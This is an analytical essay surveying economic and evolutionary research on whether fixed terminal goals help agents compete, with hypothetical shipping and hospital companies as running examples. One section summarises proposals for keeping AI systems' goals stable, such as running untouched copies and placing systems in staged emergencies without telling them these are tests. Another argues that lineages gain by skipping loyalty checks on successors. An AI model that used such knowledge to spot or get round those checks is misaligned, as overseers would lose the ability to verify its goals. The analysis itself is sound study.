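*Physical Extinction and Long-Run Pricing under Time-Varying Beliefs* (2026) describes a trader, the "dogmatist", whose share of consumption can fall to zero while she still affects the value of bonds that pay out far in the future. Her optimistic and pessimistic errors both reduce her share, but they can offset each other in the bond price. This influence is only over prices, so it would not help someone who wanted to use the resources.

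### Where patience and accuracy are not enough

If markets are incomplete, a trader who sees that others are wrong may have no way to bet against them. Blume and Easley describe a case in which over-optimistic traders push the price of an asset so high that a well-informed trader prefers to spend more now and save less. This is a sensible response to the price, but she then saves too little to survive. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) also reports an example by Beker and Chattopadhyay in which the only assets are money and one risky investment, and the market drives out a trader who has correct beliefs and is not very impatient.

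Growth brings back the attitude to risk, or something that looks like it. Many economic models measure it by a number, γ, which is higher when an agent values extra wealth much less as it gets richer. If the whole economy grows at a steady rate g, the index in Blume and Easley's example becomes:

s = log β − I + (1 − γ)g

Suppose everyone knows the truth and the economy grows by 2% a year. A trader with a discount factor of 0.99 and a γ of 2 scores −0.030. Another with a discount factor of 0.98 and a γ of 1 scores −0.020 and survives. The first trader is more patient, but she expects to be rich later, when extra wealth will mean little to her, so she spends more now. The same thing would happen in an economy without uncertainty, so Blume and Easley consider it misleading to call the effect risk aversion.

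Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, studied investors who disagree about how fast the economy will grow. Survival again depended on patience, accuracy and this third number. When investors had the same preferences, those with incorrect beliefs eventually disappeared, but Yan's calibrations suggested that this would happen extremely slowly. When preferences differed even slightly, an investor who made large, persistent errors could come to dominate the market. Small differences in preferences may therefore affect survival more than large differences in accuracy.

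The theorem also assumes that each extra unit of consumption is worth less to a trader than the one before. A charter that values the thousandth hospital as much as the first breaks this assumption. Such a goal is an advantage in steady growth, because its holder has little reason to spend early. It can be ruinous with repeated bets at favourable odds, because its holder should then stake everything on each bet. This would maximise the expected number of hospitals, but the company would almost certainly build none. A founder who wants to avoid that result would need to choose a different goal before the charter becomes permanent.

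Paying its owners can also endanger a firm. Blume and Easley describe a 1999 model by Dutta and Radner in which investors decide how much of a firm's earnings to withdraw. The policy that maximises the expected present value of the owners' dividends caps how much money the firm keeps. A long enough run of losses can then bankrupt it, and over unlimited time such a run is almost certain to occur. Firms that keep more of their earnings have a chance of surviving forever. Regular payments to hospitals would create the same risk if they left the shipping company without a reserve.

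In these models, a fixed goal that leaves an agent patient does it no harm if the agent can bet freely in an economy of limited size. Under other conditions, the agent's prospects depend on more details of what it wants, so the models do not support a simple rule that the most patient and best-informed agent wins. Even then, any loss comes mostly from what the goal is, rather than from its being fixed.

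### When preferences themselves evolve

These markets move wealth among traders whose preferences are given. In other models, preferences pass from parents to children, and the population grows or shrinks. Hansson and Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, considered a population that grows until its environment can support no more people. In equilibrium, everyone has the preferences that give the highest biological fitness. They act as if they gave equal weight to the wellbeing of an average person in every generation, including those not yet born.

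Collins (2013), in *Natural selection and saving*, explained that selection would lead people to follow the "golden rule", the rate of saving that gives the highest level of consumption every generation can sustain. In practice, Western countries save much less. The result also depends on more consumption leading to more reproductive success, an assumption that Collins (2011) thought important in *Consumption and fitness*. If people use extra income in ways that do not leave more descendants, selection need not favour saving to earn it.

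Other models of inheritance favour less patience. The anthropologist Alan Rogers, in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994), took account of sexual reproduction. A child carries only half of a parent's genes, so a benefit to the child does half as much to spread those genes as the same benefit to the parent. Rogers concluded that the long-term interest rate should reflect a discount of about one half per generation, or 2% a year, and that young adults should be less patient than their elders. Robson and Szentes (2008), in *Evolution of time preference by natural selection*, kept his basic idea but found that it does not imply the 2% figure.

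Robson and Samuelson (2009), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, found that when each individual's risks are independent of everyone else's, selection favours discounting at a rate equal to the population growth rate plus the death rate. The favoured discount rate is higher when a disaster can reduce many people's chances of survival at once. Human impatience may therefore be partly an adaptation to short and dangerous lives.

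That reasoning may not carry over to agents that reproduce differently. In a 1997 message, *Evolved Preferences*, Hanson expected the longer time horizon of asexual reproduction to win as people found ways to pass on information other than through sex. He forecast "very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians" (Bayesians update their beliefs by the rules of probability). An agent that passes everything to an exact copy does not lose half its stake with each generation, but it would still have to allow for the chance that all its copies die.

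In Hansson and Stuart's model, the favoured preferences also vary with the environment, so a fixed preference can become a disadvantage when the environment changes. According to Collins, they suggested that harsh natural environments select for people with a stronger preference for work and saving. For example, the founder of a family in a mild climate might make it a permanent terminal goal to save exactly 10% of income. If the climate turned harsh and 20% became the best rate, the family couldn't follow its neighbours in saving more. A family that wanted only to have prosperous descendants could move to 20% without changing its terminal goal.

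### Descendants who value descendants

In *On Evolved Values* (2021), Hanson expected that, with enough further evolution, people's descendants would simply and consciously value having more descendants. Evolution favours creatures that do whatever leaves the most descendants in the long run. Humans do this, or did it in the environments where they evolved, through a jumble of habits and desires they poorly understand. Hanson argued that in varied and changing environments, a creature would choose better if it knew that it wanted more descendants and worked out how to have them.

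He applied this to artificial descendants as well as biological ones, and to nearly any society they might live in. If a world government decided who could reproduce, selection would favour those who won influence over the government. If mobs enforced social norms, it would favour those who pleased the mobs. In both cases, this behaviour would be a means to having descendants.

Hanson also warned against mistaking the success of a cause for the success of the people behind it. People who work to spread the colour purple may see more of it every year, but if the work leaves them with fewer descendants than their rivals, they will dwindle, and eventually purple will too. He made the same point about building a useful bridge at the expense of one's own lineage, since future generations would then contain fewer people inclined to build bridges.

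This is a strong argument against spending that recurs in every generation. Purple's supporters spend this way, like the owner who gives away 1% a year. The argument is much weaker against a patient agent that defers its spending, because until it starts spending, it has the same reasons to grow as Hanson's descendants would.

Once the agent starts spending resources on its goal, its lineage will lose ground to any rival that keeps growing. Hanson accepted that people might care more about achieving their present values than about winning the evolutionary game, but he said they must then expect to shape less of the future. That is a loss if success means the growth of the lineage, but not if it means achieving the original goal, since the agent grew in order to spend resources on that goal.

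Hanson saw stopping evolution, or slowing it greatly, as the one way out. This would need a strong government over the whole civilisation and would work only until that civilisation met others from elsewhere in space. He also thought such stasis would risk a slow decay. He later added that there might be several stable outcomes, including one in which maximising reproduction also served other values, though the conditions for that outcome might not last. In a more recent interview, The Trajectory's *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, he warned that humanity is losing the adaptive capacities that once made civilisations robust. Without radical change, he expects the present world order to collapse and a more adaptive successor to replace it.

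A patient agent with a fixed terminal goal can be adaptive, if "adaptive" means able to change methods, customs and institutions. The warning applies more strongly to a society that treats its customs as ends, or that can protect its goals only by preventing everything else from changing. A single competitor that fixes one distant goal does not stop evolution, and its rivals will continue to test its methods.

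Selection may still remove the goal, but more slowly. Assadi suggests that in a long competition to settle space, goals that do not help an agent reproduce might gradually disappear, just as the ancestors of whales lost their feet once they no longer needed them. A deferred goal barely hinders reproduction, so selection against it would be weak. But an error that damages the goal also does the lineage no harm until it is time to spend resources on the goal. Companies whose charters had lost the word "hospitals" would grow as fast as the others, so competition would not correct the mistake.

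## What it costs to keep goals fixed while everything else changes

Competition will not correct a word dropped from the charter, so a company that wants its money to reach hospitals in a hundred years has to look for such mistakes itself. It has to question every new director, read every new version of the charter, and find out whether any new subsidiary will keep funding hospitals once it has its own money. These checks take time and money that a rival unconcerned with its successors' goals can spend on ships.

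That difference is the best reason to think that keeping a goal fixed is itself a disadvantage. A patient agent can compete as hard as any other agent and devote resources to its goal later, but only if its later versions still have that goal. Shulman could treat preserving the goal as needing almost no resources because each of his probes builds a copy of itself, and accurate copying takes few resources. But a lineage that competes for long will also replace its directors, machines and methods with kinds that did not exist when it chose its goal. Checking that a charter was copied exactly does not show how a new kind of director will act on it.

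### The price of a faithful successor

Keeping goals fixed is difficult whenever an agent hands over power. Countries have sent out colonies and hired mercenaries that later turned against them. Yet some of those colonies became very influential, and made the countries that had taken the risk very influential too. New experiences can also change a person's goals. Some people give to charity while young because they fear they will later lose the wish to, and some religious believers avoid learning things that might disturb their faith. They protect their goals by giving up money or knowledge that could have made them more powerful.

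Suppose two hospital companies have the same charter, but only one vets new directors for their values. What that company loses by vetting is a cost of keeping its goals fixed, but this loss is smaller than its total spending on interviews. Even a power-maximiser that would accept any strong successor has to check that a new director will not rob it. The hospital company's only extra expense is finding out whether an honest and capable director also cares about hospitals.

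### Doubling with and without checks

This extra burden recurs with every successor. Suppose two lineages start at the same size and redesign themselves once per cycle. One does not check its successors and doubles each cycle. The other checks them perfectly, which reduces its growth exponent by 5%, so it multiplies by 2^0.95, or about 1.93, each cycle. Its size relative to its rival halves every 20 cycles, so after 100 cycles it is 1/32 as large.

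Skipping the checks also has a downside, because some successors will lose the goal. Suppose each unchecked successor keeps the goal with probability p, and those that lose it never recover it but grow as fast as before. After n cycles, the unchecked lineage has an expected (2p)^n units of resources still serving the original goal, while the checked lineage has 2^(0.95n). The two amounts are equal when p is 2^(−0.05), or about 0.966. The table shows the results for p = 0.98 and p = 0.95, with the unchecked lineage's total resources set to 100 at each date.

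| Lineage | Size after 20 cycles | Amount serving the goal | Size after 100 cycles | Amount serving the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every successor | 50 | 50 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| No checks, 98% keep the goal | 100 | 66.8 | 100 | 13.3 |
| No checks, 95% keep the goal | 100 | 35.8 | 100 | 0.6 |

After 100 cycles, the unchecked lineage is 32 times as large as the lineage that checked every successor. If 98% of successors keep the goal, most of the unchecked lineage no longer aims to help hospitals, but it still has over four times as much to give them as the checked lineage. If only 95% keep the goal, it has less than a fifth as much to give them. Selection on size therefore favours skipping the checks even when this leaves far less for the original goal.

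The figures are invented, but they show a limit to Bostrom and Omohundro's argument that a capable agent will guard its goal. Guarding a goal is only a means of achieving it, and can hinder the goal more than it helps. A founder who cared about hospitals and expected 98% of successors to stay loyal should accept some disloyalty, because insisting that no successor may ever change the goal would leave less for hospitals.

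The founder might still have a good reason to insist on the checks. The calculation uses expected amounts, which are reliable when a lineage has many independent branches. If the company has only one successor at a time, skipping the checks for 100 cycles leaves a 13% chance that all its wealth will go to hospitals and an 87% chance that none will. A founder who wanted to be sure of building at least a few hospitals might prefer the smaller, safer sum.

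### How much stability selection favours

An agent can also use an imperfect check. Suppose a short interview lowers the growth exponent by 1% and raises the share of loyal successors from 95% to 98%. After 100 cycles, a lineage that used the interview would have about twice as much for hospitals as one that checked perfectly, and eleven times as much as one that never checked.

Selection on size may also favour some checking. In the table, successors lose only their interest in hospitals, but a change of values might also make them lazy or reckless. If every successor that lost the goal also stopped growing, an unchecked lineage with a p of 0.95 would be only about a fifth the size of the checked lineage after 100 cycles. Successful agents therefore gain something by making successors like themselves, because they pass on whatever made them successful.

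These two pressures suggest that selection will favour an intermediate amount of value stability, because a lineage that checks too much grows slowly and one that checks too little loses the traits that helped it grow. If this is correct, values will continue to drift even among very capable agents, giving selection new values to act on. An agent with a perfectly fixed goal would then be more stable than is best for competing.

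The best amount of stability probably depends on how new the environment is. In a crowded market with familiar technology, a company has little to gain by hurrying. In unclaimed territory, or with a new kind of machine that has many undiscovered uses, the first mover can gain a great deal. It is also harder there to check that successors keep the goal, because the company's tests were designed for older models. If checking always reduces the growth exponent by 5%, a lineage that grows by only 2% per cycle serves the goal better without checks only if fewer than about one successor in a thousand would lose it. A lineage that grows tenfold per cycle does better without checks even if almost 11% of its successors lose the goal each cycle.

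All this is conjecture, and the historical evidence for it is weak. Governments have differed greatly in how strictly they impose values on their citizens, and the most powerful societies today are not the strictest. But strict governments differ from others in many ways, and people often flee them, so their relative weakness may have little to do with the effort of keeping values stable.

A single agent can face a similar disadvantage when it reflects on its goals. If the hospital company's directors fear that counting the sailors injured on cheap ships might change what they ultimately want, they must either do it slowly, while someone checks whether their goals are changing, or refuse to do it. Refusing saves time and protects the goal, but directors who never examine their charter will not discover that a clause about wooden hulls was only ever a means to that goal.

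### Whether checking could become cheap

The argument that keeping goals fixed is a lasting burden is weaker if machines can do the checking. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argued that artificial general intelligence would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for at least millions of years. They first considered simple copying errors. A computer can perform each part of a calculation several times on separate hardware and continue with the most common answer. The number of copies needed grows only with the logarithm of the calculation's length, so the institution can make such errors extremely rare with modest extra computing resources.

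That protects a goal from damaged hardware but not from learning. An AI system working in the world has to take in new facts, and doing so might shift its values even if every calculation is correct. Finnveden and his co-authors therefore proposed checks that no human institution can carry out. An institution staffed by AI systems could store an untouched copy of the original system and run it whenever a difficult decision arose. It could explain the situation to several copies, with the evidence in a different order each time, and see whether they reached the same verdict. It could return its workers to a tested state after each task, and have less-experienced copies supervise any that needed to keep their memories. Before trusting a new system, it could run thousands of conversations with copies of it, or place them in staged emergencies without telling them that these were tests.

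A way of checking an AI system's goals can be useful and feasible but still too expensive for a company that has to compete. For much of their argument, Finnveden and colleagues assumed an institution that already dominates the world, which could use very inefficient checks because it could stop anyone else from using systems that skipped them. They accepted that the most thorough tests could be expensive, though an institution might reserve these for systems that had already aroused suspicion. They also roughly estimated, partly from invented numbers, the cost of having a human-level AI system analyse every part of its own network. Their estimate was within a couple of orders of magnitude of the cost of training the system. That could mean anything from 1% of the training budget, which a competitor might hardly notice, to a hundred times that budget, which would ruin it.

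A better reply is that an agent might do most of the work only once, by developing a general method for checking minds and then applying it to every successor. A civilisation that was taking stars apart for energy could easily spare the resources for a check, and it would lose far more if a successor turned against it. But this reply depends on the problem staying the same while the minds change. A very advanced AI system could perhaps check a human-level one in minutes and still struggle to check another as advanced as itself. If competitors keep inventing new kinds of mind, they may keep needing new kinds of check. Even if checking eventually becomes trivial, the lineages with the most resources by then may be those that skipped it earlier.

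Checking that a goal had stayed the same would be easiest if an agent kept it in a separate component. The agent could then replace its knowledge and methods and copy the goal across unchanged. Current AI systems have no such component. They are large trained networks in which nobody can point to one part that holds the goal and another that holds the knowledge. Keeping some part labelled "goal" constant would not guarantee that the system kept pursuing the same goal. Finnveden and his co-authors allowed that future systems might be similar, since people also seem to store their values as a mixture of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking.

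Even if the goal is stored in a separate component, the agent still understands it through other concepts that it keeps revising. The shipping company might preserve the word "hospitals" and still have to decide what it covers once most patients are treated at home. An institution could avoid such questions by halting philosophy, or even technology, and *AGI and Lock-in* includes both among the extreme options. A world government might survive that, but a company with rivals would be at a disadvantage, like the company that had to keep building in wood.

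### How fixed wants help in unfamiliar places

All these checks depend on the agent knowing which of its wants to protect. Bounded agents often do not know, and research on how human wants evolved helps explain why. It also shows that fixed wants can make an agent more adaptable.

In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001), the economist Arthur Robson studied an individual facing a two-armed bandit, a gambling machine with two levers and unknown payouts. Each payout is an amount of consumption, which affects the individual's expected number of offspring. Robson found that an individual with a utility function based on expected offspring could adapt quickly to any payouts by following a simple rule of thumb, without forming beliefs about probabilities. He also found that any rule that works for every possible set of payouts must lead to the same choices as that utility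 function.

In this model, behaviour changes while wants stay fixed. A forager born with a taste for fat and sugar can move into a valley none of her ancestors saw, learn which slopes have the best food, and do well there without new terminal goals. This supports the view that fixed goals leave strategy free to change.

Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, compare the arrangement to a firm whose owner sets the manager's incentives and leaves the daily decisions to him. A forager knows where food is this season, but she could not easily discover which diets helped thousands of generations have healthy children. Her inherited tastes reflect that information.

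Selection depends only on how many children she has, so why should she want food rather than simply wanting children? Robson and Robalino answer that one person has too few children to learn from. In their example, option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, while option B has these probabilities reversed. Someone who tries each option once, chooses the one that produced more offspring, and tosses a coin after a tie will settle on the worse option a third of the time. Not counting the trial births, she can expect 14/9 offspring, compared with 15/9 for someone born preferring A. After ten generations, the experimenter's family would be half the size of the other person's.

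Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, made a similar point about the chess program Deep Blue. The program could not calculate to the end of the game, so it looked a limited number of moves ahead and scored each position by the remaining pieces and their placement. The programmers cared only about winning, but the program chose its moves as if a queen were worth having for its own sake. Computer scientists have since tested the same idea by giving learning agents internal rewards for intermediate steps.

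In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, Vromen objected that Robson's account of human wants ignores several relevant ideas from other evolutionary research, and that including them gives a somewhat different picture of human behaviour. If people follow many separate rules of thumb rather than one utility function, it is even harder to say which of their goals are terminal.

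### When means become ends

The food and the queen are both means that an agent treats as ends. In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) worked out when selection will produce such agents. In their model, an agent decides whether to take an opportunity, such as a meal that is risky to reach. It survives long enough to reproduce with probability p if it takes the meal and q if it does not. It estimates both probabilities from imperfect signals, and it must interpret every signal by the same rule, however reliable the signal is.

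The agent values success at 1 and may also value eating for its own sake, by an amount y. It eats whenever y plus the estimated benefit of eating, δ, is greater than zero. Samuelson and Swinkels showed that selection favours the value of y for which

E(p − q | δ = −y) = 0

The agent should be undecided exactly when eating and abstaining are equally good on average. An agent that interprets its signals correctly already does this, so its best y, the liking it has for eating itself, is zero, and it should care only about success. An agent that misinterprets them will usually do better with some liking or dislike for eating. Selection can produce such a liking in small steps by favouring creatures that enjoy carrots slightly more. It would be far harder for selection to produce a creature born knowing what vitamin A does.

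One of their examples shows how the correction works. The agent can see exactly how risky each meal is, and p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Its real chance of success without the meal is always one third, but its guess at that chance is random, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the agent cares only about success, it succeeds 50% of the time. Giving it the best level of liking for food, y = 1/3, raises that to 52.5%. An agent that knew both probabilities would succeed 55.6% of the time.

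Now suppose food becomes plentiful. The chance of success without any particular meal rises to 80%, while the agent's guesses remain as bad as before. An agent that cares only about success now succeeds 73% of the time. One that has inherited the liking for food succeeds only 63% of the time, because it still takes risks for meals it no longer needs.

Samuelson and Swinkels mainly explained why such wants arise and discussed changed conditions only briefly. They noted that people have good reason to resist the urge to put on twenty pounds of fat before winter, because their risks of starvation differ from those that shaped the urge. In general, they advised treating a strong urge as evidence about what worked in the past, then deciding how much weight to give it.

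A person would find it hard to make her terminal goals permanent. She enjoys food and loves her children for their own sake, and she could not tell by introspection which of these wants natural selection had produced as a means to something else. If she made them all permanent, she would keep the urge to put on fat along with the love. If she left them all open to revision, she would have to judge when a want had stopped being useful, and she has these wants because people like her judged such things badly.

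A desire that resists evidence can sometimes even be useful. Samuelson and Swinkels compared snakes with mushrooms. Suppose each crossing of a snake-infested swamp carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite, and the walker otherwise notices no danger. Someone who wrongly believes the swamp is safe and crosses it every day has about a 31% chance of dying within a year, and each crossing they survive seems to confirm the belief. Suppose also that a poisonous mushroom kills 2 in 1,000 of the people who eat it and makes the rest ill. It is deadlier on a single try, but almost everyone who eats one survives and can learn from the mistake. A fear that persists whatever people say is therefore more useful with snakes than with mushrooms.

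In other cases, how strong a want should be depends on the situation. A hunter may have good information about whether this week's hunt is too dangerous but poor information about whether he can safely leave a steak uneaten. In another of Samuelson and Swinkels's examples, the best y is 3/8 when the food is in front of the agent and 1/8 when it is not. An agent with one fixed liking for food would have to compromise between the two values.

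People's values also change when they are hungry and as they grow older. Finnveden and his co-authors found this unsurprising, because the goals that best serve reproductive success vary with circumstances. An AI system that explicitly pursued the result its training rewarded would have much less need to change its goals. But pursuing the result directly is not always best for a bounded agent. In the risky meals example, the agent that cares only about success does 10.5 percentage points better than the agent with a fixed liking for food when food is plentiful, and 2.5 points worse when it is scarce. If the chance of plenty is below about 19%, the agent with the fixed liking does better on average.

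## When a fixed goal is an advantage in bargaining and rivalry

Rivals and trading partners may behave differently once they learn that an agent's goal cannot change, whereas a forager's fixed tastes do not make food more plentiful. Pirates, for example, have less reason to seize a ship if they know its owner will never pay a ransom. Refusing to pay looks foolish once they have the ship, but an owner known to refuse may never have a ship seized.

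### Binding oneself

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling showed how an agent can gain by giving up some of its own choices. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows this. The buyer says he will pay no more than $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe him. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $16,001 would now cost him $21,001 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him, so he would rather walk away. If the seller prefers $16,000 to no sale, the buyer gets the house at that price.

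The seller must know about the bet, and it must be hard to undo. Schelling pointed out that the seller could offer the third party a small sum to cancel it. The third party might well agree, since the bet pays nothing if the house sells for $16,000. A buyer who hated paying more than $16,000 would not have this problem, because no third party could release him from his own preference. A fixed terminal goal can therefore bind an agent more firmly than a contract, unless somebody else can rewrite the goal.

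Threats often need the same support. A merchant might threaten to sue over a broken crate when the case would cost more than the crate. The carrier will ignore him if it expects him to reconsider. If it knows that he values revenge for its own sake, it will take the threat seriously, and he will seldom have to sue. Schelling noted that a skilled negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as someone who really is.

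Promises can also fail for lack of commitment. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* retells Schelling's case of a kidnapper whose victim promises not to inform on him. He has no reason to believe her, because she would lose nothing by breaking her word. Schelling suggested that she confess to a terrible crime of her own, so that each could inform on the other, but few victims have committed one.

In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, the economist Robert Frank (1987) argued that people's tastes can commit them to a course of action. Blushing embarrasses a liar, but someone known to blush has a great advantage where others must trust her. Frank extended the idea to emotions in *Passions within Reason* (1988). Collins (2012) explains in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* that, in Frank's account, guilt can stop a person from cheating when cheating would pay, and anger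 can make her punish a cheat even when punishment costs more than it recovers.

Ross and Dumouchel objected in *Emotions as strategic signals* that Frank's theory amounts to the philosopher David Gauthier's "constrained maximization", which had already met severe criticism. Gauthier held that it is rational to become someone who cooperates with other cooperators even when cheating would bring a greater benefit. The usual objection is that a rational person who is free to choose will still gain more by cheating when it is time to act, so she will cheat, and her partners will expect it.

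This objection is less of a problem for fixed terminal goals. Someone who wants to keep her word for its own sake does not give up what she most wants by keeping it. But she still has to convince her partners that she has this goal and will not lose it.

### Appointing a manager who wants something else

Economists have calculated what this kind of commitment could be worth to competing firms. John Vickers (1985) and Fershtman and Judd (1987, *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*) modelled strategic delegation, in which owners who care only about profit choose what their managers will pursue.

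Suppose two shipping companies sell cargo space on the same route. The price is 120 minus the total number of units they offer, and each unit costs 30 to provide. If the rival offers q units, a profit-seeking company does best by offering (90 − q)/2 units. When both follow this rule, each offers 30 units at a price of 60 and makes a profit of 900.

Now suppose one owner publicly appoints a manager whose pay depends one quarter on profit and three quarters on revenue. Costs affect only the profit part, so the manager acts as if a unit cost 7.5 instead of 30. If the rival offers q units, he will offer (112.5 − q)/2. The rival knows he will offer more than the owner would have, so it offers less. They settle at 45 and 22.5 units, and the price falls to 52.5.

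| Situation | First company's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both managers seek profit | 900 | 900 |
| First manager is aggressive, and the rival knows it | 1012.5 | 506 |
| First manager is aggressive, but the rival does not know and offers 30 | 773 | 562.5 |
| First owner restores the profit goal after the rival has cut its offer | 1139 | 759 |
| Both owners appoint aggressive managers | 648 | 648 |

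The gain comes entirely from the rival selling less in response. If the rival doesn't know about the appointment, the aggressive manager sells too much and earns less than an ordinary one would.

Once the rival has cut its offer to 22.5 units, the first owner would like the manager to seek profit again, because the manager would then offer 33.75 units and earn 1139. But a rival that foresees this will not cut its offer, and both companies will earn 900 again. An owner who cannot revise the manager's goal therefore earns 112.5 more than one who can. The goal is the same in both cases, so the cost of fixity is −112.5.

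The manager's goal need not be permanent, however. Fershtman and Judd assumed only that owners seldom change these contracts and that the contracts stay in force for a substantial time. If the rival must decide this season how many ships to send, a contract that binds the manager until the ships sail is enough. Permanence would matter only for decisions that depend on the more distant future, such as whether the rival should build a new port.

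To be useful, a permanent goal must also be the right one. In this example, a company whose charter permanently commits it to maximising profit retreats and earns 506. Its owner would do better to give the manager a different goal and make that goal hard to change.

The rival's owner can do the same. When both do, each picks a manager who acts as if a unit cost 18 less than it does. Each company then offers 36 units and earns 648. Both owners would prefer to return to earning 900 each, but an owner who alone went back to a profit-seeking manager would earn only 576. Customers benefit because the price falls from 60 to 48.

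### Fixing the goal and leaving the method free

An owner could also order the manager to offer exactly 45 units. If everyone knows the demand in advance, this works as well as changing the manager's goal. But suppose the 120 in the price formula will turn out to be either 90 or 150, with equal probability, and only the managers will know which before they decide. Two ordinary profit-seekers would then earn 1000 each on average. A company that has publicly ordered its manager to offer 45 units would average 1012.5, while one whose aggressive manager can respond to demand would average 1112.5, so the rigid order loses almost all of the advantage.

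Fershtman and Judd made the same general point about uncertain markets, where owners want managers who can react to what they find. This is probably the best economic case for combining a fixed goal with flexible methods. The rival retreats because it knows the manager's goal, and the manager can still adapt to a poor season.

Uncertainty can also make a distorted goal more expensive. If each company's costs vary independently, owners distort their managers' goals less, because a manager who mostly ignores costs makes larger mistakes when costs turn out high.

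The best goal depends on how the companies compete. Suppose they offer somewhat different services and set prices rather than quantities. Each sells 96 units minus twice its own price plus its rival's price, and a unit still costs 30. Two profit-seeking managers will each charge 52, and each company will earn 968. If one owner openly appoints a manager who acts as if a unit cost 27, he will cut his price, the rival will cut too, and his company will earn about 955. If the rival never found out, his company would earn about 964.

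In this market, owners want managers who are known to be gentle. If both managers act as if a unit cost 33, they will charge 54 and each company will earn 1008. An aggressive goal fixed while the companies competed on quantity would become a handicap if they began to compete on price.

The distortion also shrinks as the number of competitors grows. In the original market, when every owner delegates and there are two companies, managers act as if a unit cost 18 less than it really does. The difference falls to about 8 with ten companies and 0.9 with a hundred, because each company has too little influence on the others for their reactions to matter much.

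### Whether firms do this

A US rule change allowed a test by requiring public firms to publish details of their executives' pay from 2006 or 2007, depending on when their financial year ended. Bloomfield (2018), in *Compensation Disclosures and the Weaponization of Executive Pay*, studied industries in which aggressive conduct by one firm should make others hold back. Before the change, about 15% of firms in these industries tied their chief executive's pay partly to revenue. Roughly another 10% did so for the first time in the first year under the new rule.

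Large firms have more influence on their rivals, so the theory predicts that they will be more likely to adopt such pay. More than 15% of firms with above-median market shares adopted it in that year, compared with less than 7% of the others. Bloomfield found no similar pattern in industries where aggression should provoke more aggression.

Firms that adopted revenue-based pay also increased their production costs by about 5%, which suggests that they produced more. Their rivals appear to have noticed, since a firm's own production costs fell by 2.6% when its rivals' reliance on such pay rose by one standard deviation, but only after the disclosure rule took effect.

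These results fit the model well, although Bloomfield acknowledged that sorting industries by how firms compete is notoriously difficult. Another possible explanation is that revenue-based pay protects executives from cost changes they do not control, but Bloomfield found no shifts in executives' exposure to risk that might have supported it. An earlier test, *Executive compensation in oligopolies* (2000), did not confirm its own model's predictions. But it came out before the disclosure rule, and strategic delegation should have little effect when rivals cannot see the contracts. Neither test concerns goals that last longer than a pay contract.

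### Which preferences spread

Owners choose their managers' goals deliberately, but Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari (1992) considered how preferences evolve through selection. In their approach, people's preferences guide their actions, their actions determine their material payoffs, and those payoffs determine which preferences spread. Someone who wants something other than the material payoff may still receive more of it than someone who pursues it directly.

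In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A responder who wants only money will accept $1, but one who is known to hate unequal divisions, and would refuse anything below $4, will be offered $4. If proposers can't tell the two apart and most responders want only money, both will be offered $1, and the one who hates unequal divisions will refuse it and get nothing. Akdeniz and van Veelen suggested in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* (2021) that games of this kind can explain more about human morality than the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people choose at the same time whether to cooperate or cheat.

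Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) generalised the idea in *What to maximize if you must*, showing that in almost every game, and for almost every kind of distortion in what a player wants, some degree of distortion benefits the player. No selection process in which types with higher payoffs grow faster will remove such distortions.

The shipping example shows why small distortions are often worthwhile. If a manager acts as if a unit cost 1 less than it does, and the rival does not react, his company loses only 0.25 of its 900 profit. If the rival notices and cuts back, the company gains about 9.8. A small departure from the most profitable choice reduces profit very little, while even a small cutback by the rival raises it by more. Where companies set prices, the same reasoning favours a small distortion in the opposite direction.

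The result depends heavily on whether others can observe a person's preferences. Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo (2001) studied large populations in which people meet in small groups and can't observe each other's preferences. Under these conditions, selection generally favours people who simply pursue their own material payoffs. Someone with an unusual preference still acts against her material interest, but others don't change their behaviour in response because they can't see the preference.

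Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007) studied how stable outcomes depend on how likely people are to see each other's preferences. When people can see them, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning in this model that no other way of playing would give people a higher average payoff. When they cannot, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own action. Even a very small chance of seeing a partner's preferences can destabilize some inefficient outcomes.

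The efficiency result is consistent with the two owners ending up at 648 instead of 900, because Fershtman and Judd's owners could choose only mixtures of profit and revenue. Dekel and his co-authors allowed any preference, including ones whose holders cooperate with each other and lose nothing against everyone else. Such preferences can spread if their holders can recognise each other.

People can reliably recognise a preference only if it is hard to fake. A blush is a useful signal because few people can blush at will, and communes with demanding rules may deter people who would only pretend to share their beliefs. Heifetz and colleagues found that pure payoff-maximisers need not prevail even when people observe preferences imperfectly.

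Each person in these models keeps the same preferences throughout, so in that sense the models support fixed goals. But when conditions change, other preferences spread through the population and the old ones decline. A lineage that made a successful preference permanent would keep its advantage only as long as the game stayed the same.

### When both sides are rigid

The advantage of being rigid also depends on having a flexible opponent. The standard example in game theory is Chicken. Suppose two ships approach each other in a narrow channel. If both slow down, they pass safely and each captain scores 3. If one keeps up speed and the other pulls aside, the first scores 4 and the second scores 1. If neither slows down, they collide and both score 0.

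Now suppose some captains visibly cannot slow down, while the rest pull aside for them and slow down for each other. A rigid captain does very well while most others are flexible. As rigid captains become more common, they meet each other more often, and their advantage disappears when they make up half the population. Everyone then scores 2 on average, although a population of flexible captains would score 3. If each captain loses 8 points in a collision, the advantage disappears when only a tenth are rigid. Selection in this game therefore favours some inflexibility but stops well short of making everyone inflexible.

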